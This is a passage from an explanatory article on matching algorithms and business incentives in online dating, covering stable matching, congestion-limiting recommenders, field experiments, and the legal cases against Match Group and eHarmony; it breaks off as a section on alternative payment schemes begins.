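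The researchers also compared how highly users ranked their actual and predicted partners. Deferred acceptance gave men partners they ranked 64 places higher on average and women partners they ranked 57 places higher, about 4% of the full ranking. But this gain may not be real, because users choose people partly for reasons the researchers can't see, and the method therefore tends to rank users' actual partners too low. When Hitsch and colleagues tested the method on simulated matches that already came from deferred acceptance, they found an even larger apparent improvement of about 115 places. They concluded that the site was approximately efficient and that a central matchmaker would have added little.

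That conclusion needs some caution, because a method that shows a 115-place gain when there is none could miss a modest real one. The researchers also counted only the best match for users who had several on the site, whereas deferred acceptance gave each person one partner. They did not check whether deferred acceptance paired the same people as the site, because the random terms changed the couples in every run.

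More importantly for long-term relationships, the researchers could not see whether anyone went on a date or married. They measured efficiency by the preferences people showed in their first emails. A site could do very well on this measure and still produce the matches A1–B1 and A2–B2.

The team tried to predict how closely married couples match in age and education, after adjusting the sample to resemble the general population. The predicted correlation between spouses' ages was 0.73, compared with 0.85 in actual marriages. For education it was only 0.19, compared with 0.60. One explanation is that people often meet at school or work, where others have a similar education, so their marriages depend on opportunity as well as preference. Another is that some of the random variation in emails came from mistakes that people correct before they marry. When the team removed the terms for this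 random variation from the model, the predicted correlation for education rose to 0.53.

A later experiment suggests that easier search can change who matches with whom. Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, studied a platform where users normally incur a cost to learn what a potential partner thinks of them. When some users received this information free, they matched with people less like themselves. An earlier version of the paper, *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets*, reports that obstacles to searching made the platform significantly less efficient. The result from the 2003 site therefore may not apply to other services, especially apps where the company decides whom each user sees.

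### What Hinge has said about its algorithm

The best-known use of Gale and Shapley's work in dating is Hinge's "Most Compatible" feature, which suggests one person a day. Engadget's *Hinge uses AI to suggest a 'most compatible' date every day* (2018) reported that the new feature combined machine learning with the Gale–Shapley algorithm. Machine learning predicts users' preferences, mainly from their behaviour, and the algorithm uses those predictions to find pairs.

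Jean-Marie McGrath, Hinge's director of communications, told Brit + Co that no other dating app used the algorithm. According to Elite Daily, the feature also draws on what users enter when they join, such as their religion, whether they have children, and their answers to three prompts. Bustle describes Hinge's system as only "partially modeled after" Gale–Shapley.

These descriptions don't specify which side proposes or how Hinge handles users who are interested in more than one sex. They also don't establish that the daily suggestions are stable. If Hinge runs the standard procedure, each user is suggested to only one other person that day, which would prevent it from recommending a few popular people to everyone. Stability would mean that, according to the preferences Hinge's model predicts, no two people would both prefer each other to their suggestions that day. That is a much weaker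 claim than that the people Hinge pairs are right for each other.

### Where dating departs from the theory

In Gale and Shapley's model, everyone can rank everyone else before the procedure starts. Carla can't rank men she has never met, and the speed-dating research suggests that much of what she will feel about a particular man appears only once they have met. A service can fill the gaps with predictions, but one good or bad date may change her ranking and make a previously stable matching unstable. The service could update the rankings after every date and run the procedure again, but it would still learn only about the men she met.

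The model also assumes a fixed group of people, while users of a dating service constantly leave and return. Suppose a fourth woman, Fay, joins the earlier example, and she and Ben are each other's first choice. Ben now rejects Carla, who proposes to Paul. Paul prefers Carla to Dana, so Dana ends up single. Fay's arrival has changed the result for everyone except Ema and Idris. Such changes do little harm if the matches are suggestions for the next day, but few people would want a service to rearrange couples who have been together for a year whenever someone new joins.

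Hitsch and colleagues describe a partial answer to this problem, a model by Hiroyuki Adachi in which people meet at random and decide whether to accept each other or keep looking. As the disadvantage of waiting falls towards zero, the couples who form become the same as those in a stable matching. But the model assumes that whenever two people leave together, identical people immediately replace them. Real dating pools don't refill this way, and the people in them may become less suitable for each other over time if those who find partners easily leave first.

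A dating service also recommends people rather than assigning them. Roth notes that some institutions can enforce an unstable assignment. For example, US high-school athletes sign letters of intent that effectively prevent them from negotiating with other colleges. A dating service cannot do this, which could make stability more important, but its users usually see several profiles, can ignore all of them and can keep looking after they match. Sekiya and colleagues argue that stability and safety for proposers are therefore not essential in themselves when a platform only makes recommendations. Deferred acceptance can still help in other ways, such as by limiting how many people see the same profile.

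The guarantee of a stable matching also requires two separate groups. In a same-sex market, everyone belongs to a single pool, and there may be no stable matching at all. Gale and Shapley showed this with an example about roommates, which works equally well for four gay men. Adam likes Bilal best, Bilal likes Chen best, and Chen likes Adam best. All three rank Dev last. There are only three ways to form two pairs:

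| Pairs | Who would leave for each other |
|---|---|
| Adam–Bilal and Chen–Dev | Bilal and Chen |
| Bilal–Chen and Adam–Dev | Chen and Adam |
| Adam–Chen and Bilal–Dev | Adam and Bilal |

Whoever is with Dev wants to leave, and one of the other two would rather be with that person than with his own partner. Dev's own preferences make no difference. The same problem can arise in a pool that includes bisexual users, because the pool may not divide into two groups interested only in each other.

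A service can avoid the problem by ranking every pair with a reciprocal score that is the same for both people, such as the product. It pairs the two people with the highest score, removes them from the pool and repeats. If no two pairs have the same score, the result is stable according to the scores, because no two people would both score higher with each other than with their assigned partners. But such a score treats two people as if they valued the match equally. For Carla and Idris, the product replaces her 0.9 and his 0.3 with 0.27 for both, so the stability depends on ignoring that she is much more interested than he is.

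## Sharing out attention among users

Deferred acceptance gives each person one partner, but a dating app gives each user a list of people, and the same person can appear on thousands of lists. If the app fills every list with the people most likely to exchange likes with that user, a few users get more attention than they can answer, a problem known as congestion, and many others hardly appear at all.

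### Why the likeliest matches crowd together

The chance of a mutual like depends in large part on habits that vary little from pair to pair, such as how often a user logs in and what share of likes she returns. Suppose Dana logs in every day and returns half the likes she receives, while Ema logs in every other day and returns a quarter. For a man who is equally likely to like either of them, the chance of a mutual like is four times as high with Dana. If his list is ranked by that chance, Dana would appear above Ema even if he were three times as likely to like Ema. The same is true for most other men, so Dana appears near the top of a great many lists.

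Sekiya and colleagues found this pattern in CoupLink's records for Kanto, the region around Tokyo. The top 0.1% of women received 4.6% of all recommendations, or 46 times an equal share. They stood out mainly for returning likes unusually often, not for being more attractive or active. But their mutual likes led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's did. When the researchers simulated this kind of ranking with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, many women appeared on nobody's list.

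Congestion therefore also harms the men, who use their likes on women who are unlikely to talk to them. This harm may not show up in the app's success count, which includes each of Dana's mutual likes.

### Counting effective dates

Sekiya and colleagues call a mutual like a "date". To account for congestion, they assume that a woman with several dates on the same day picks one at random to get to know better, and they call that one an "effective date".

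If a man is one of k + 1 men with a mutual like, his chance of being the one she picks is 1/(k + 1). Nobody knows k in advance, so the researchers average over the possible values, using a Poisson distribution, which describes how many unlikely events happen when there are many opportunities for them. If a woman expects m mutual likes in a day, each one counts as

(1 − e^(−m)) / m

of an effective date. Together they count as m times this, or 1 − e^(−m).

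Suppose Dana expects three mutual likes today. Together they count as 0.95 effective dates, or about 0.32 each. If Dana, Ema and Carla expect one each instead, each mutual like counts as 0.63, because there is still a 37% chance that the woman gets none. The total doubles to 1.90.

The formula 1 − e^(−m) is also the chance that a woman gets at least one mutual like, so the total is roughly the number of women who get any mutual like that day. It doesn't measure how well the couples suit each other. A woman's second mutual like adds nothing to her count, although having a choice might help her find someone better. The count also restarts every day, so a woman with one new mutual like a day would have 30 effective dates in a month, far more than most people could develop into anything deeper. The researchers say they chose the random pick to keep the discount simple, not to describe how relationships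 form.

### A limit on expected mutual likes

One way to reduce congestion is to limit how many men the app can show each woman to, and use ordinary deferred acceptance to choose them. But a woman notices how many likes and mutual likes she gets, and does not know how many men have seen her profile. Showing her to a hundred men produces one mutual like on average if each man has a 1% chance of a mutual like with her, but only 0.1 if each has a 0.1% chance.

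Sekiya and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of likes or mutual likes instead, a method they call exposure-constrained deferred acceptance. Each woman still provisionally keeps the men she ranks highest, up to the point where their combined expected mutual likes reach her limit. If fully accepting the last man would exceed that limit, she accepts only the fraction that fits, and the app shows her to him with that probability.

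The full procedure would be slow on a large platform, but the app can use a shortcut when both sides rank each other by the chance of a mutual like. It sorts all possible pairs from the highest chance to the lowest and goes through them once. For each pair, it sets the probability of showing the woman to the man to the smallest of three numbers: 1, the number of places left on his list, and her remaining limit divided by the pair's chance of a mutual like. This gives the same result as the full procedure because every later pair has a lower chance, so no woman has a reason to drop a man she has already accepted.

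Suppose three men can each see one woman, and each woman has a limit of 0.4 expected mutual likes. The chances of a mutual like are:

| Man | With Carla | With Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Idris | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Paul | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Without a limit, all three men see Carla and nobody sees Dana. With the limit, the app first shows Carla to Idris, which leaves 0.10 of room under her limit. Showing her to Ben would use 0.25, so he sees her with a probability of 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 40%, and sees Dana with the remaining 60% probability. Carla has then reached her limit, so the app shows Dana to Paul.

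The expected number of mutual likes falls from 0.75 to 0.67, but effective dates rise from 0.53 to 0.57 by the formula above. Dana gains the most, and Carla loses almost half her expected mutual likes. Idris gains because he has less competition for Carla's attention, and Paul gains slightly because Dana has more time for him. Ben is worse off even after the discount for congestion, as his effective dates fall from 0.18 to 0.16.

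### What the simulation found

The researchers tested the method on predictions for about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in Kanto, with 65 profiles for each man. They tried several limits and chose the one that gave the most effective dates.

| Recommender | Mutual likes per man | Effective dates per man | Men with at least one mutual like | Women with at least one mutual like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest mutual likes first | 0.1231 | 0.0579 | 5.1% | 8.6% |
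| CoupLink's existing recommender | 0.1182 | 0.0584 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| At most 140 men see each woman | 0.1033 | 0.0605 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| At most 1.5 expected mutual likes per woman | 0.0928 | 0.0623 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

The new method produced 25% fewer mutual likes and 8% more effective dates than showing the likeliest mutual likes first. More women got at least one mutual like, but a man's chance of getting any fell by about a fifth. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a mutual like with a busy woman is worth. If women can keep up two or three promising conversations at once, the formula discounts these likes too heavily, and the gain in effective dates could disappear.

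The best limit was loose enough to affect only the few women who attracted the most mutual likes. The average woman expected only 0.15 a day, a tenth of the limit. Strict limits worked less well. In the smaller simulation, ordinary deferred acceptance with a limit of 25 men per woman produced no more effective dates than having no limit, because it ruled out too many promising pairs. Raising the limit to 40 increased effective dates by about 5%.

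### The experiment on CoupLink

From January 13 to 26, 2026, CoupLink used the new method in Kanto, with the limit of 1.5 expected mutual likes. It kept its existing recommender in Kansai and Tokai, the regions around Osaka and Nagoya. Sekiya and colleagues compared the change in Kanto with the change in the other two regions over the same period, so that a holiday or national advertising campaign would not distort the result.

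The study tested the new recommender on whole regions because users affect each other. If half the men in Tokyo had it, they would send their likes to different women, which would change how many rivals the other men had. Only 0.003% of users moved between the regions during the study, so little of this interference occurred.

The table shows the estimated effect of the new method, with standard errors in brackets. The last column leaves out the top 0.1% of receiver-days, where a receiver-day is one woman's results for one day.

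| Outcome | All users | Without the top 0.1% of receiver-days |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per woman | +0.264 (0.059) | +0.334 (0.058) |
| Mutual likes per man | −0.002 (0.002) | +0.003 (0.002) |
| Effective dates per man | +0.002 (0.001) | +0.003 (0.001) |
| Messages sent per man | −0.002 (0.001) | 0.000 (0.001) |
| Messages sent per woman | −0.004 (0.002) | 0.000 (0.002) |

Among all users, women received more likes and people sent slightly fewer messages, but mutual likes and effective dates did not clearly change. Without the top 0.1%, effective dates and the share of women with at least one mutual like rose, and messages did not change.

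The researchers present the second comparison as a way to understand the first, and they got similar results when they left out the top 0.5% or 1%. The second comparison helps locate the effect, but it is a poor measure of the overall benefit because the new method moves attention from the top women to others. Leaving out the top women removes most of the losses and keeps the gains, so almost any redistribution would look good by this test.

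Those losses arguably matter less because the top women's mutual likes rarely led to a conversation. Their low message rate could mean that they had too many matches to answer, or that they returned likes without much interest. If they were mostly uninterested, CoupLink could address this more directly by multiplying the score by the predicted chance of a conversation. That would move attention away from women who return every like and then say nothing, without limiting popular women who do reply.

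Among the other 99.9% of users, effective dates rose but messages did not. An effective date is meant to represent a mutual like that has a chance of becoming something deeper, and an exchange of messages is the next step CoupLink can observe. The results for these users are therefore also less encouraging than the rise in effective dates suggests, though a small increase in messages might have been too hard to detect in two weeks.

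Another weakness of the design is that only one area received the new method and only one served as a comparison. A local event in Kanto during those two weeks would look like an effect of the recommender. The usual standard errors are unreliable with so few areas, and the researchers describe theirs as suggestive. The increase in likes is large enough to be fairly convincing, but the changes in effective dates and messages are not.

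The experiment also did not measure whether users met in person or formed relationships. It is evidence that a platform can spread likes more evenly without a large drop in mutual likes, but not that doing so will help more people find a partner.

### Making interest scarce

A platform can also help people show which of their likes are serious, without changing the lists. In *Propose with a rose?*, Lee and Niederle (2014) tested this at two online dating events in South Korea in 2008, with 613 participants in total. Nearly all were college graduates, and none had ever married.

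Participants had five days to look at profiles and propose a date to up to ten people. They could attach a "virtual rose" to a proposal to show special interest. A randomly chosen 20% of participants had eight roses, and everyone else had two. Recipients then had four days to accept up to ten proposals. The company then sent the people in each new pair each other's phone numbers.

Recipients accepted only 295 of 1,921 proposals. Among otherwise similar proposals, a rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or about 20%. People might have saved their roses for recipients who were likely to accept anyway, so Lee and Niederle also estimated the effect using only the random difference in how many roses people had. That estimate was similar, at 4.1 points, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Having more roses did help, with women who had eight averaging 0.71 accepted proposals,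 compared with 0.38 for women who had two.

The roses worked best when the sender ranked above the recipient on the company's index of desirability, which combined income, looks, education and other traits. When someone in the top 30% proposed to someone in the middle 40%, a rose raised the chance of acceptance by 12 percentage points, probably because the recipient would otherwise have doubted that the sender was serious. People in the top 30% did not respond to roses, perhaps because they already assumed that others were interested in them.

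Roses can reduce congestion only to a limited extent, because online daters tend to write to people more desirable than themselves, while a rose helps most when sent to someone less desirable than the sender. About 30% of the roses went to people in the most desirable group, where they had no effect. Many participants, including 69% of the women, also left some roses unused even though they sent proposals without one.

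The main losers could be people who send proposals without a rose, if recipients accept those with roses instead. Lee and Niederle found some evidence against this. Among people of middling desirability with up to three proposals, those who received a rose accepted 0.26 more proposals in total. But this result comes from only 97 people, and almost all of the effect was among men. The experiment also doesn't show that everyone would benefit from having eight roses, since most of the eight-rose group's competitors had only two. A rose also does nothing for people who receive no proposals, and roughly a third of participants received none.

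Lee and Niederle say they cannot tell whether roses made people better off overall. That would require deciding, for example, whether one date for everyone is better than several dates for a few. They also did not follow the couples after the company sent out the phone numbers.

### Showing people fewer options

Many dating apps already limit choice. Tinder and Bumble limit swipes, Hinge limits likes, and Coffee Meets Bagel limits the number of profiles it shows each day (Rios, Saban and Zheng, 2022, *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*).

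Showing each user fewer people can lead to more matches because each user then faces less competition. Suppose ten women and ten men all see each other, each person chooses one favourite, and their tastes are unrelated. A woman's favourite chooses her one time in ten, so on average there is one mutual choice in the whole group. If the app divides the same people into five groups of two women and two men, a woman's favourite chooses her half the time, and the average rises to five across all the groups.

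The disadvantage is that people choose from a worse selection. In the smaller groups, 80% never see the person they would have liked best out of ten. People with unusual requirements lose the most, because a short list may include nobody who meets those requirements. People whom nearly everyone wants also lose, because choosing freely among all ten would have had little downside for them.

Economists have studied such limits mostly with mathematical models. According to Rios and colleagues, Halaburda and colleagues showed in 2018 that a platform that restricts choice can survive alongside others that charge different prices. In 2021 Kanoria and Saban showed that hiding information about users' quality can considerably improve a platform's results. This gives less desirable people more chances, but people who would have used the information to avoid them are worse off. Neither result shows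 how short a real app's list should be.

### Choosing whom to show, and when

Rios and colleagues worked with a large US dating app that showed each user between three and nine profiles a day. With so few profiles, the order in which two people see each other matters. If Ben likes Carla before she has seen him, he joins her backlog, the group of people who have liked her but whom she hasn't yet seen. Showing her someone from the backlog is a good use of one of her daily profiles because a match then needs only her like.

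The researchers also found that people become more selective after getting a match. The evidence came from a change in the company's algorithm that gave some users extra matches for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Each additional recent match reduced the chance that a user liked the next profile by at least 3%.

Their algorithm predicts likes in both directions and how often each person logs in. It then chooses which profiles to show each user to maximise expected matches over today and tomorrow, minus a penalty for the likes that new matches will prevent. As a result, it tends to hold back Carla's backlog when she already has several recent matches. In simulations, about 80% of the improvement came from finding better pairs and 20% from accounting for how past matches reduce likes.

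For one week in August 2020, the app used the algorithm in Houston and kept its own in Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth. Matches in Houston rose from 704 the week before to 890, while likes fell from 11,083 to 10,091. Matches hardly changed in the other two markets combined. The algorithm produced an estimated 27 extra matches a day, an increase of about 27%. A second experiment, in Austin, also found a clear improvement.

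By contrast, CoupLink's experiment produced more likes but no clear change in mutual likes. A platform that judged both changes by likes would have kept CoupLink's new recommender and rejected the one in Houston. But the Houston evidence is also limited, since the experiment had one treated market and only one week of results. It also counted every match equally, so it doesn't show whether the extra matches went mostly to people who already had some.

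Ben loses out if he has to wait in Carla's backlog because she has had success with others. People who are predicted to receive few likes may also lose their places to people with better chances. The effect on Carla is more worrying for anyone who wants a lasting relationship. The researchers found that the algorithm keeps up the rate of likes partly by showing people more attractive profiles when they have more recent matches. If Carla has become selective because she is enjoying a conversation with Paul, this is a bad time to show her more attractive profiles. The algorithm tries to correct her lack of interest, although she may have lost interest because the app has already introduced her to someone suitable.

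### Fairness between users

A platform could also aim for fairness directly, but it first needs a definition. In *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, Yoji Tomita and Tomohiko Yokoyama use a test from fair-division theory. Ben envies Omar if Ben would expect more mutual likes with Omar's positions in women's lists than with his own. A set of recommendations is fair if no one envies another person of the same sex.

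Showing everyone in random order would pass this test, but it would waste many places on people with little interest in each other. The researchers instead maximise Nash social welfare, the product of users' expected mutual likes rather than the sum. Suppose one set of lists gives Omar 1.8 expected mutual likes and Ben 0.2, while another gives them 0.9 each. The first set has the higher sum (2.0 compared with 1.8), but the second has the higher product (0.81 compared with 0.36) because multiplication heavily penalises leaving anyone with almost nothing. The method adjusts the men's and women's lists in turn, holding the other side's fixed.

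The researchers simulated both methods with preferences estimated from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating platform. Maximising the sum gave 111.4 expected mutual likes and 765 cases in which one user envied another. Maximising the product reduced these cases to 45, but expected mutual likes fell by 19% to 90.4.

That is a large loss, given that the 765 cases were only about 1% of all possible pairs of users of the same sex. A platform can choose a compromise between the two methods. On data from about 550 speed-daters, a compromise close to the fair method reduced the cases of envy from 8,460 to 376 and lost only 7% of the matches. But the researchers had to use a faster, approximate version of both methods on this larger dataset. A simpler method found 180 expected matches there, compared with 160 for the approximate sum and 149 for the compromise, so fairness probably reduced matches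 by more than 7%.

The fair method hurts users who would have had the most mutual likes, along with anyone who loses a match because the total falls. Unpopular users get better positions, but they don't become equal to everyone else. Women may still like Ben less often than Omar wherever the two men appear, and the test doesn't count this as envy. The test also uses only predicted mutual likes, so a platform could pass it while giving one man ten promising introductions and another man ten poor ones. These results all come from simulations, and the researchers leave tests with real users for later work.

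Tomita objects that methods that spread attention can sacrifice individual users by giving them worse lists than they could have had. Under the exposure-limited method, for example, Ben has 0.16 effective dates. Given what Idris and Paul see, he would have about 0.19 if he always saw Carla, but the app shows him Dana more often because this helps other people.

Tomita's alternative, MODE, is designed to give each user who sends the first like the list that is best for them, given everyone else's lists. To rank women for Ben, it multiplies the chance that he likes each woman by the chance that she accepts him, which depends partly on how many men she prefers to him are likely to write to her too. Changing everyone's lists changes the competition, so MODE repeats the calculation until the lists stop changing. If they start to repeat instead, it stops and keeps the best set it has found.

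In simulations with about 1,000 users of each sex on a dating platform, MODE produced over 10% more expected mutual likes than other methods that give each user a fixed list. It reduces crowding by moving a popular woman down Ben's list if he is likely to lose out to his rivals. But it protects only the people who send the first like. The lists meet MODE's standard as long as every man has the best one available to him, even if Carla still receives more likes than she can answer or Dana receives none.

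## What the platform earns when users find a partner

Better rankings and fairer ways of sharing out attention help users only if companies adopt them, but a dating company that charges by the month can lose money when its introductions lead to relationships.

### The cost of a short search

Suppose Carla pays an app $30 a month and finds a partner after three months. The company earns $90 from her, but a nine-month search would have earned it $270. To make up the difference, it needs two more customers who each search for three months. If her new partner, Paul, was also paying and would also have searched for nine months, the company loses another $180 and needs four such customers instead of two.

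Their departure also leaves fewer people for everyone else to meet, which makes the app slightly less attractive to join.

Carla can't easily tell whether any of this affects her introductions. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (2019) describes online dating as a principal–agent problem, in which one party relies on another that knows more and may want something different. The company knows which men it could have shown Carla, but she sees only those it chose. If her search takes nine months, the reason might be bad luck, a shortage of suitable men nearby, or a recommender that works against her interests.

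### When better matching lowers profits

Economists have identified conditions in which a matchmaker would choose to match people badly. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, found that a matchmaker with more power over prices may offer worse technology if customers value the service highly, because it then loses more revenue from each customer who leaves. When a large pool makes the service more valuable to other users, a matchmaker also has a reason to keep people searching.

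Patient customers weaken the incentive to match well even when matchmakers compete. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, Wu and Padmanabhan explain that people who want to settle down soon will pay extra for a service that works quickly, but people in no hurry will stay with a cheaper, less effective one.

*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) distinguishes between two ways a platform can improve, which are introducing people faster and learning more about who suits whom. In the paper's model, each person's tastes are a point on a circle, and two people suit each other better the closer their points are. The platform knows only whether two people are within a certain distance, and it introduces only pairs who are. Each couple then leaves the platform and gradually learns how well they fit. If the fit is poor, they separate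 and can pay a fee to search again.

If γ is the chance that a match lasts and φ is the fee for each return, the platform earns an average of

(1/γ − 1) × φ

from each user. Suppose the fee is $60 and a quarter of matches last. The average user has three failed relationships before one that lasts, and pays $180. If better information raises the share that last to a half, the average user has one failed relationship and pays $60.

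Faster introductions, unlike better information about fit, bring more users back to the platform, because people who can quickly meet someone new become choosier and more of them leave their partners. A monopoly platform therefore profits from faster search and loses from better information, even after it adjusts its fee, although users benefit from both.

This result depends on strong assumptions. There is only one platform, and new users arrive at the same rate however good it is, so a good reputation doesn't attract more of them. New users also search free the first time, so the platform can't charge them more for better introductions. Antler and colleagues argue that the result would still hold with a monthly fee or a small income from advertising, but neither change accounts for word of mouth.

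*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) gives a monopoly platform more control by letting it choose exactly who meets whom. Everyone agrees on who is desirable. In the simplest version, each side has two types of people, and the platform charges them all the same limited fee. It shows desirable people to less desirable ones more often than to each other. The desirable people refuse, so both people in the pair keep searching and paying. More data makes matches worse here, because the platform needs to know how desirable each person is in order to arrange introductions that will fail.

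The platform's incentive to delay depends on the limit on its fee. If a good partner were worth $270 to Carla and the platform could charge her $270 for the first introduction, it would have no reason to delay. If it can charge only $30 a month, it needs nine months to collect as much. Gieselmann shows that a platform may also prefer a long search if users would rather see advertisements than pay, or if they are overconfident about how soon they will find someone.

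*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025) reaches the more reassuring conclusion that a monopoly has no incentive to keep people single for longer if they pay only while they are single and it can offer a menu of plans with different prices and introductions. One explanation is that customers who expect a slow search will pay less for each month of it. This requires them to anticipate the delay, which Gieselmann's overconfident users fail to do.

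### When good matching pays

A poor service earns more from each customer only if customers put up with it. Suppose that in any month a user has a chance s of finding a partner and a chance q of giving up. The average subscription then lasts 1/(s + q) months. At $30 a month, a good service and a poor one might compare as follows:

| | Good service | Poor service, patient users | Poor service, impatient users |
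|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of finding a partner | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Monthly chance of giving up | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Average subscription | 4 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| Revenue per user | $120 | $300 | $120 |
| Users who find a partner | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The poor service earns two and a half times as much as the good one if users are patient, but no more than the good one if they are impatient, even though only a fifth of the impatient users find a partner. Worse matching raises revenue per user only if it lowers the chance of finding a partner by more than it raises the chance of giving up.

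*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi et al., 2026) found that users of a large Japanese dating platform were more likely to leave when they got few matches. The first few matches made the most difference to whether someone was still active a month later. People with few matches may have been less interested to begin with, so this doesn't prove that more matches would have kept them.

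The table also leaves out new customers. If Carla meets Paul on an app, her single friends will hear about it. Two of them joining would make up for her early departure in the first example. If she complains about the app for nine months, they may not join.

Competition can help too. According to Wu and Padmanabhan, it keeps profit margins low, so a company loses less when a customer leaves and needs better technology to attract the next one. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) shows that a platform that limits choice can charge more than its competitors. But there is less competition than the number of apps suggests. Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge and The League, so someone who leaves Tinder for Hinge is still its customer.

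In a survey of 500 dating app users cited by INSEAD Knowledge, 36% said they had found a relationship of at least six months through an app. We can't tell from this figure whether a company with different incentives would have produced more relationships.

### Evidence that a company made its matches worse

The models show only that a company could gain from poor matching. Wu and Padmanabhan say they are not accusing matchmaking firms of deliberately providing substandard technology. Strong evidence of deliberate conduct would be an internal experiment in which one recommender led to more relationships, but managers chose another because it earned more.

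Wu and Padmanabhan describe a similar decision at a recruiting firm. A senior executive told them that the firm's technology was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could replace them, so the firm tried a less effective version. This is a second-hand account of one unnamed company in another industry, but it shows that managers can notice the conflict and act on it.

The pattern of recommendations is weaker evidence. In Gieselmann's model, a platform prolongs the search by showing people to others who will reject them. An app that shows its most popular users to everybody can have much the same effect by accident, as the congestion on CoupLink suggests. If Ben's app kept showing him women who never replied, an outsider could not tell whether it was prolonging his search on purpose or by accident.

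It is easier to document companies charging for information that would help people match, such as what a potential partner thinks of them, as the platform that Yoo and colleagues studied does. A company that sells this information has a reason to leave it out of the free service, even if its recommender is as good as it can make it. Free users then search more slowly than they could. Many industries openly do this, so it is not evidence that the company also selects worse partners for its users.

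A system could also learn to avoid good matches without anyone intending it to. Kishimoto and colleagues, two of whom work at the Japanese internet company CyberAgent, call user retention the ultimate goal of most platforms and designed a recommender to maximise it. The recommender estimates how each user's number of matches affects their chance of staying, then favours the introductions that raise those chances most. If another match would raise Ben's chance of staying from 50% to 70% and Omar's from 90% to 91%, the recommender prioritises Ben.

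In a simulation with artificial users, the method retained more users than a recommender that maximised matches, although it produced only about 70% as many matches. It also retained the most users in a simulation based on real data from the Japanese platform. This could help unpopular users, who would get more of the matches. But the researchers count users as retained if they log in the following month, so someone who leaves with a partner counts as a loss, just like someone who gives up.

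The method uses the number of matches people have but not the quality of those matches. If a company added data on quality, the system might learn that excellent matches make people leave, and recommend fewer of them.

### The lawsuit over addictive design

On Valentine's Day 2024, a group of users filed a proposed class action in California against Match Group, claiming that the company designed its apps to be addictive instead of helping people find relationships (Ortutay, 2024, *Dateless?*). The complaint covered Tinder, Hinge and The League, and alleged that game-like features "lock users into a perpetual pay-to-play loop" (MLex, *Litigation alleging dating apps have addictive design (US)*).

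*Tinder, Hinge Seek Arb. In 'Preposterous' Addictive Apps Suit* (Berg, 2024) reports that Match Group called the allegations "preposterous" and said the users had agreed to arbitration when they opened their accounts. Top Class Actions, a website about such lawsuits, adds that the company pointed to countless users who had started relationships and then deleted the apps. An app can lead some people to a partner and others to compulsive use, so those successes do not settle the matter. Heavy use does not show that people benefit either, since users may swipe mostly on impulse.

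In December 2024, a federal magistrate judge ruled that the claims belonged in arbitration. The court case ended a year later, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025). The court therefore never decided whether the apps are addictive or whether Match Group put profits ahead of users' relationships. Arbitration is usually private, so the public may never see the evidence.

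### What the eHarmony judgment covered

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the country's consumer regulator, sued eHarmony in 2023. Justice Horan decided the case in Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v eHarmony, Inc* (2026), a judgment of August 25, 2026. He found that eHarmony had broken consumer law in how it described its prices and memberships:

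| What eHarmony told people | What it left out or got wrong |
|---|---|
| They could engage in "free dating" | Free members saw only blurred photographs and could send each person at most one text message |
| Plans cost "from" a certain amount a month (until July 2024) | Paying monthly added a compulsory fee |
| Each plan had a monthly price | The site did not prominently show the total as a single figure |
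| Plans lasted 6, 12 or 24 months | They renewed for 12 months at full price unless the member acted first |
| A one-month subscription was available | The shortest plan was six months |
| Members could withdraw after signing up | Cancellation took effect only at the end of the period, without a refund |

In one example from the eharmony judgment, a 12-month plan paid monthly cost $323.28 and then renewed for $514.80. Renewals cost up to five times as much as the first subscription, according to PPC Land's *eharmony faces penalties as court finds renewals up to 5 times higher*. The court deferred its decision on penalties and compensation.

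None of the claims concerned how well eHarmony matches people. The judgment describes its compatibility quiz of about 80 questions, and a former executive testified that the quiz was based on "research-based psychology", but the judge did not have to decide whether the scores predict anything. The case shows that eHarmony misled people about what they were buying, but not that it gave them worse partners to keep them paying.

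The Dutch decision on Breeze concerned a different problem, discrimination in who gets recommended. In 2025 Match Group settled *Candelore v. Tinder*, a decade-old case about Tinder's former practice of setting prices by age.

### The industry in late 2026

Dating companies are under pressure to keep their customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Match Group had 13.8 million paying users, 5% fewer than a year earlier, according to FinancialContent's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). They paid an average of $21.19 a month, up 3%, but revenue still fell 2.5% to $891.2 million. Bumble, a smaller competitor, missed analysts' sales forecasts for the same quarter, according to FinancialContent's *Bumble (NASDAQ:BMBL) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations* (2026).

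The decline is uneven. *Match-Aktie nach Umsatzprognose unter Druck* (trend.at, 2026) reported in August that Tinder showed signs of stabilising and Hinge was still growing. Match Group's shares nevertheless fell 9% in after-hours trading because its revenue forecast disappointed investors.

Match Group remains very profitable. Its quarterly profit rose from $161 million to $174.4 million, according to *Match Group, Inc. Q3 Profit Climbs* (2026), and its operating margin rose from 24.2% to 30.1%. The earlier quarter, in 2025, included a $61 million legal settlement charge. Without it, that quarter's margin would have been about 31%, so the underlying business did not become more profitable.

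These figures cannot show whether Match Group's apps are getting better or worse at matching people, because the number of payers falls by one whether a user cancels because she is getting married or because nobody replies to her. The decline might lead the company to try harder to keep its current customers, or to decide that it needs more success stories to attract new ones.

### Other ways to pay

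A different payment scheme could weaken the conflict. The table shows what a company would earn from Carla under four schemes with invented prices, if she goes on one first date a month while she is searching:

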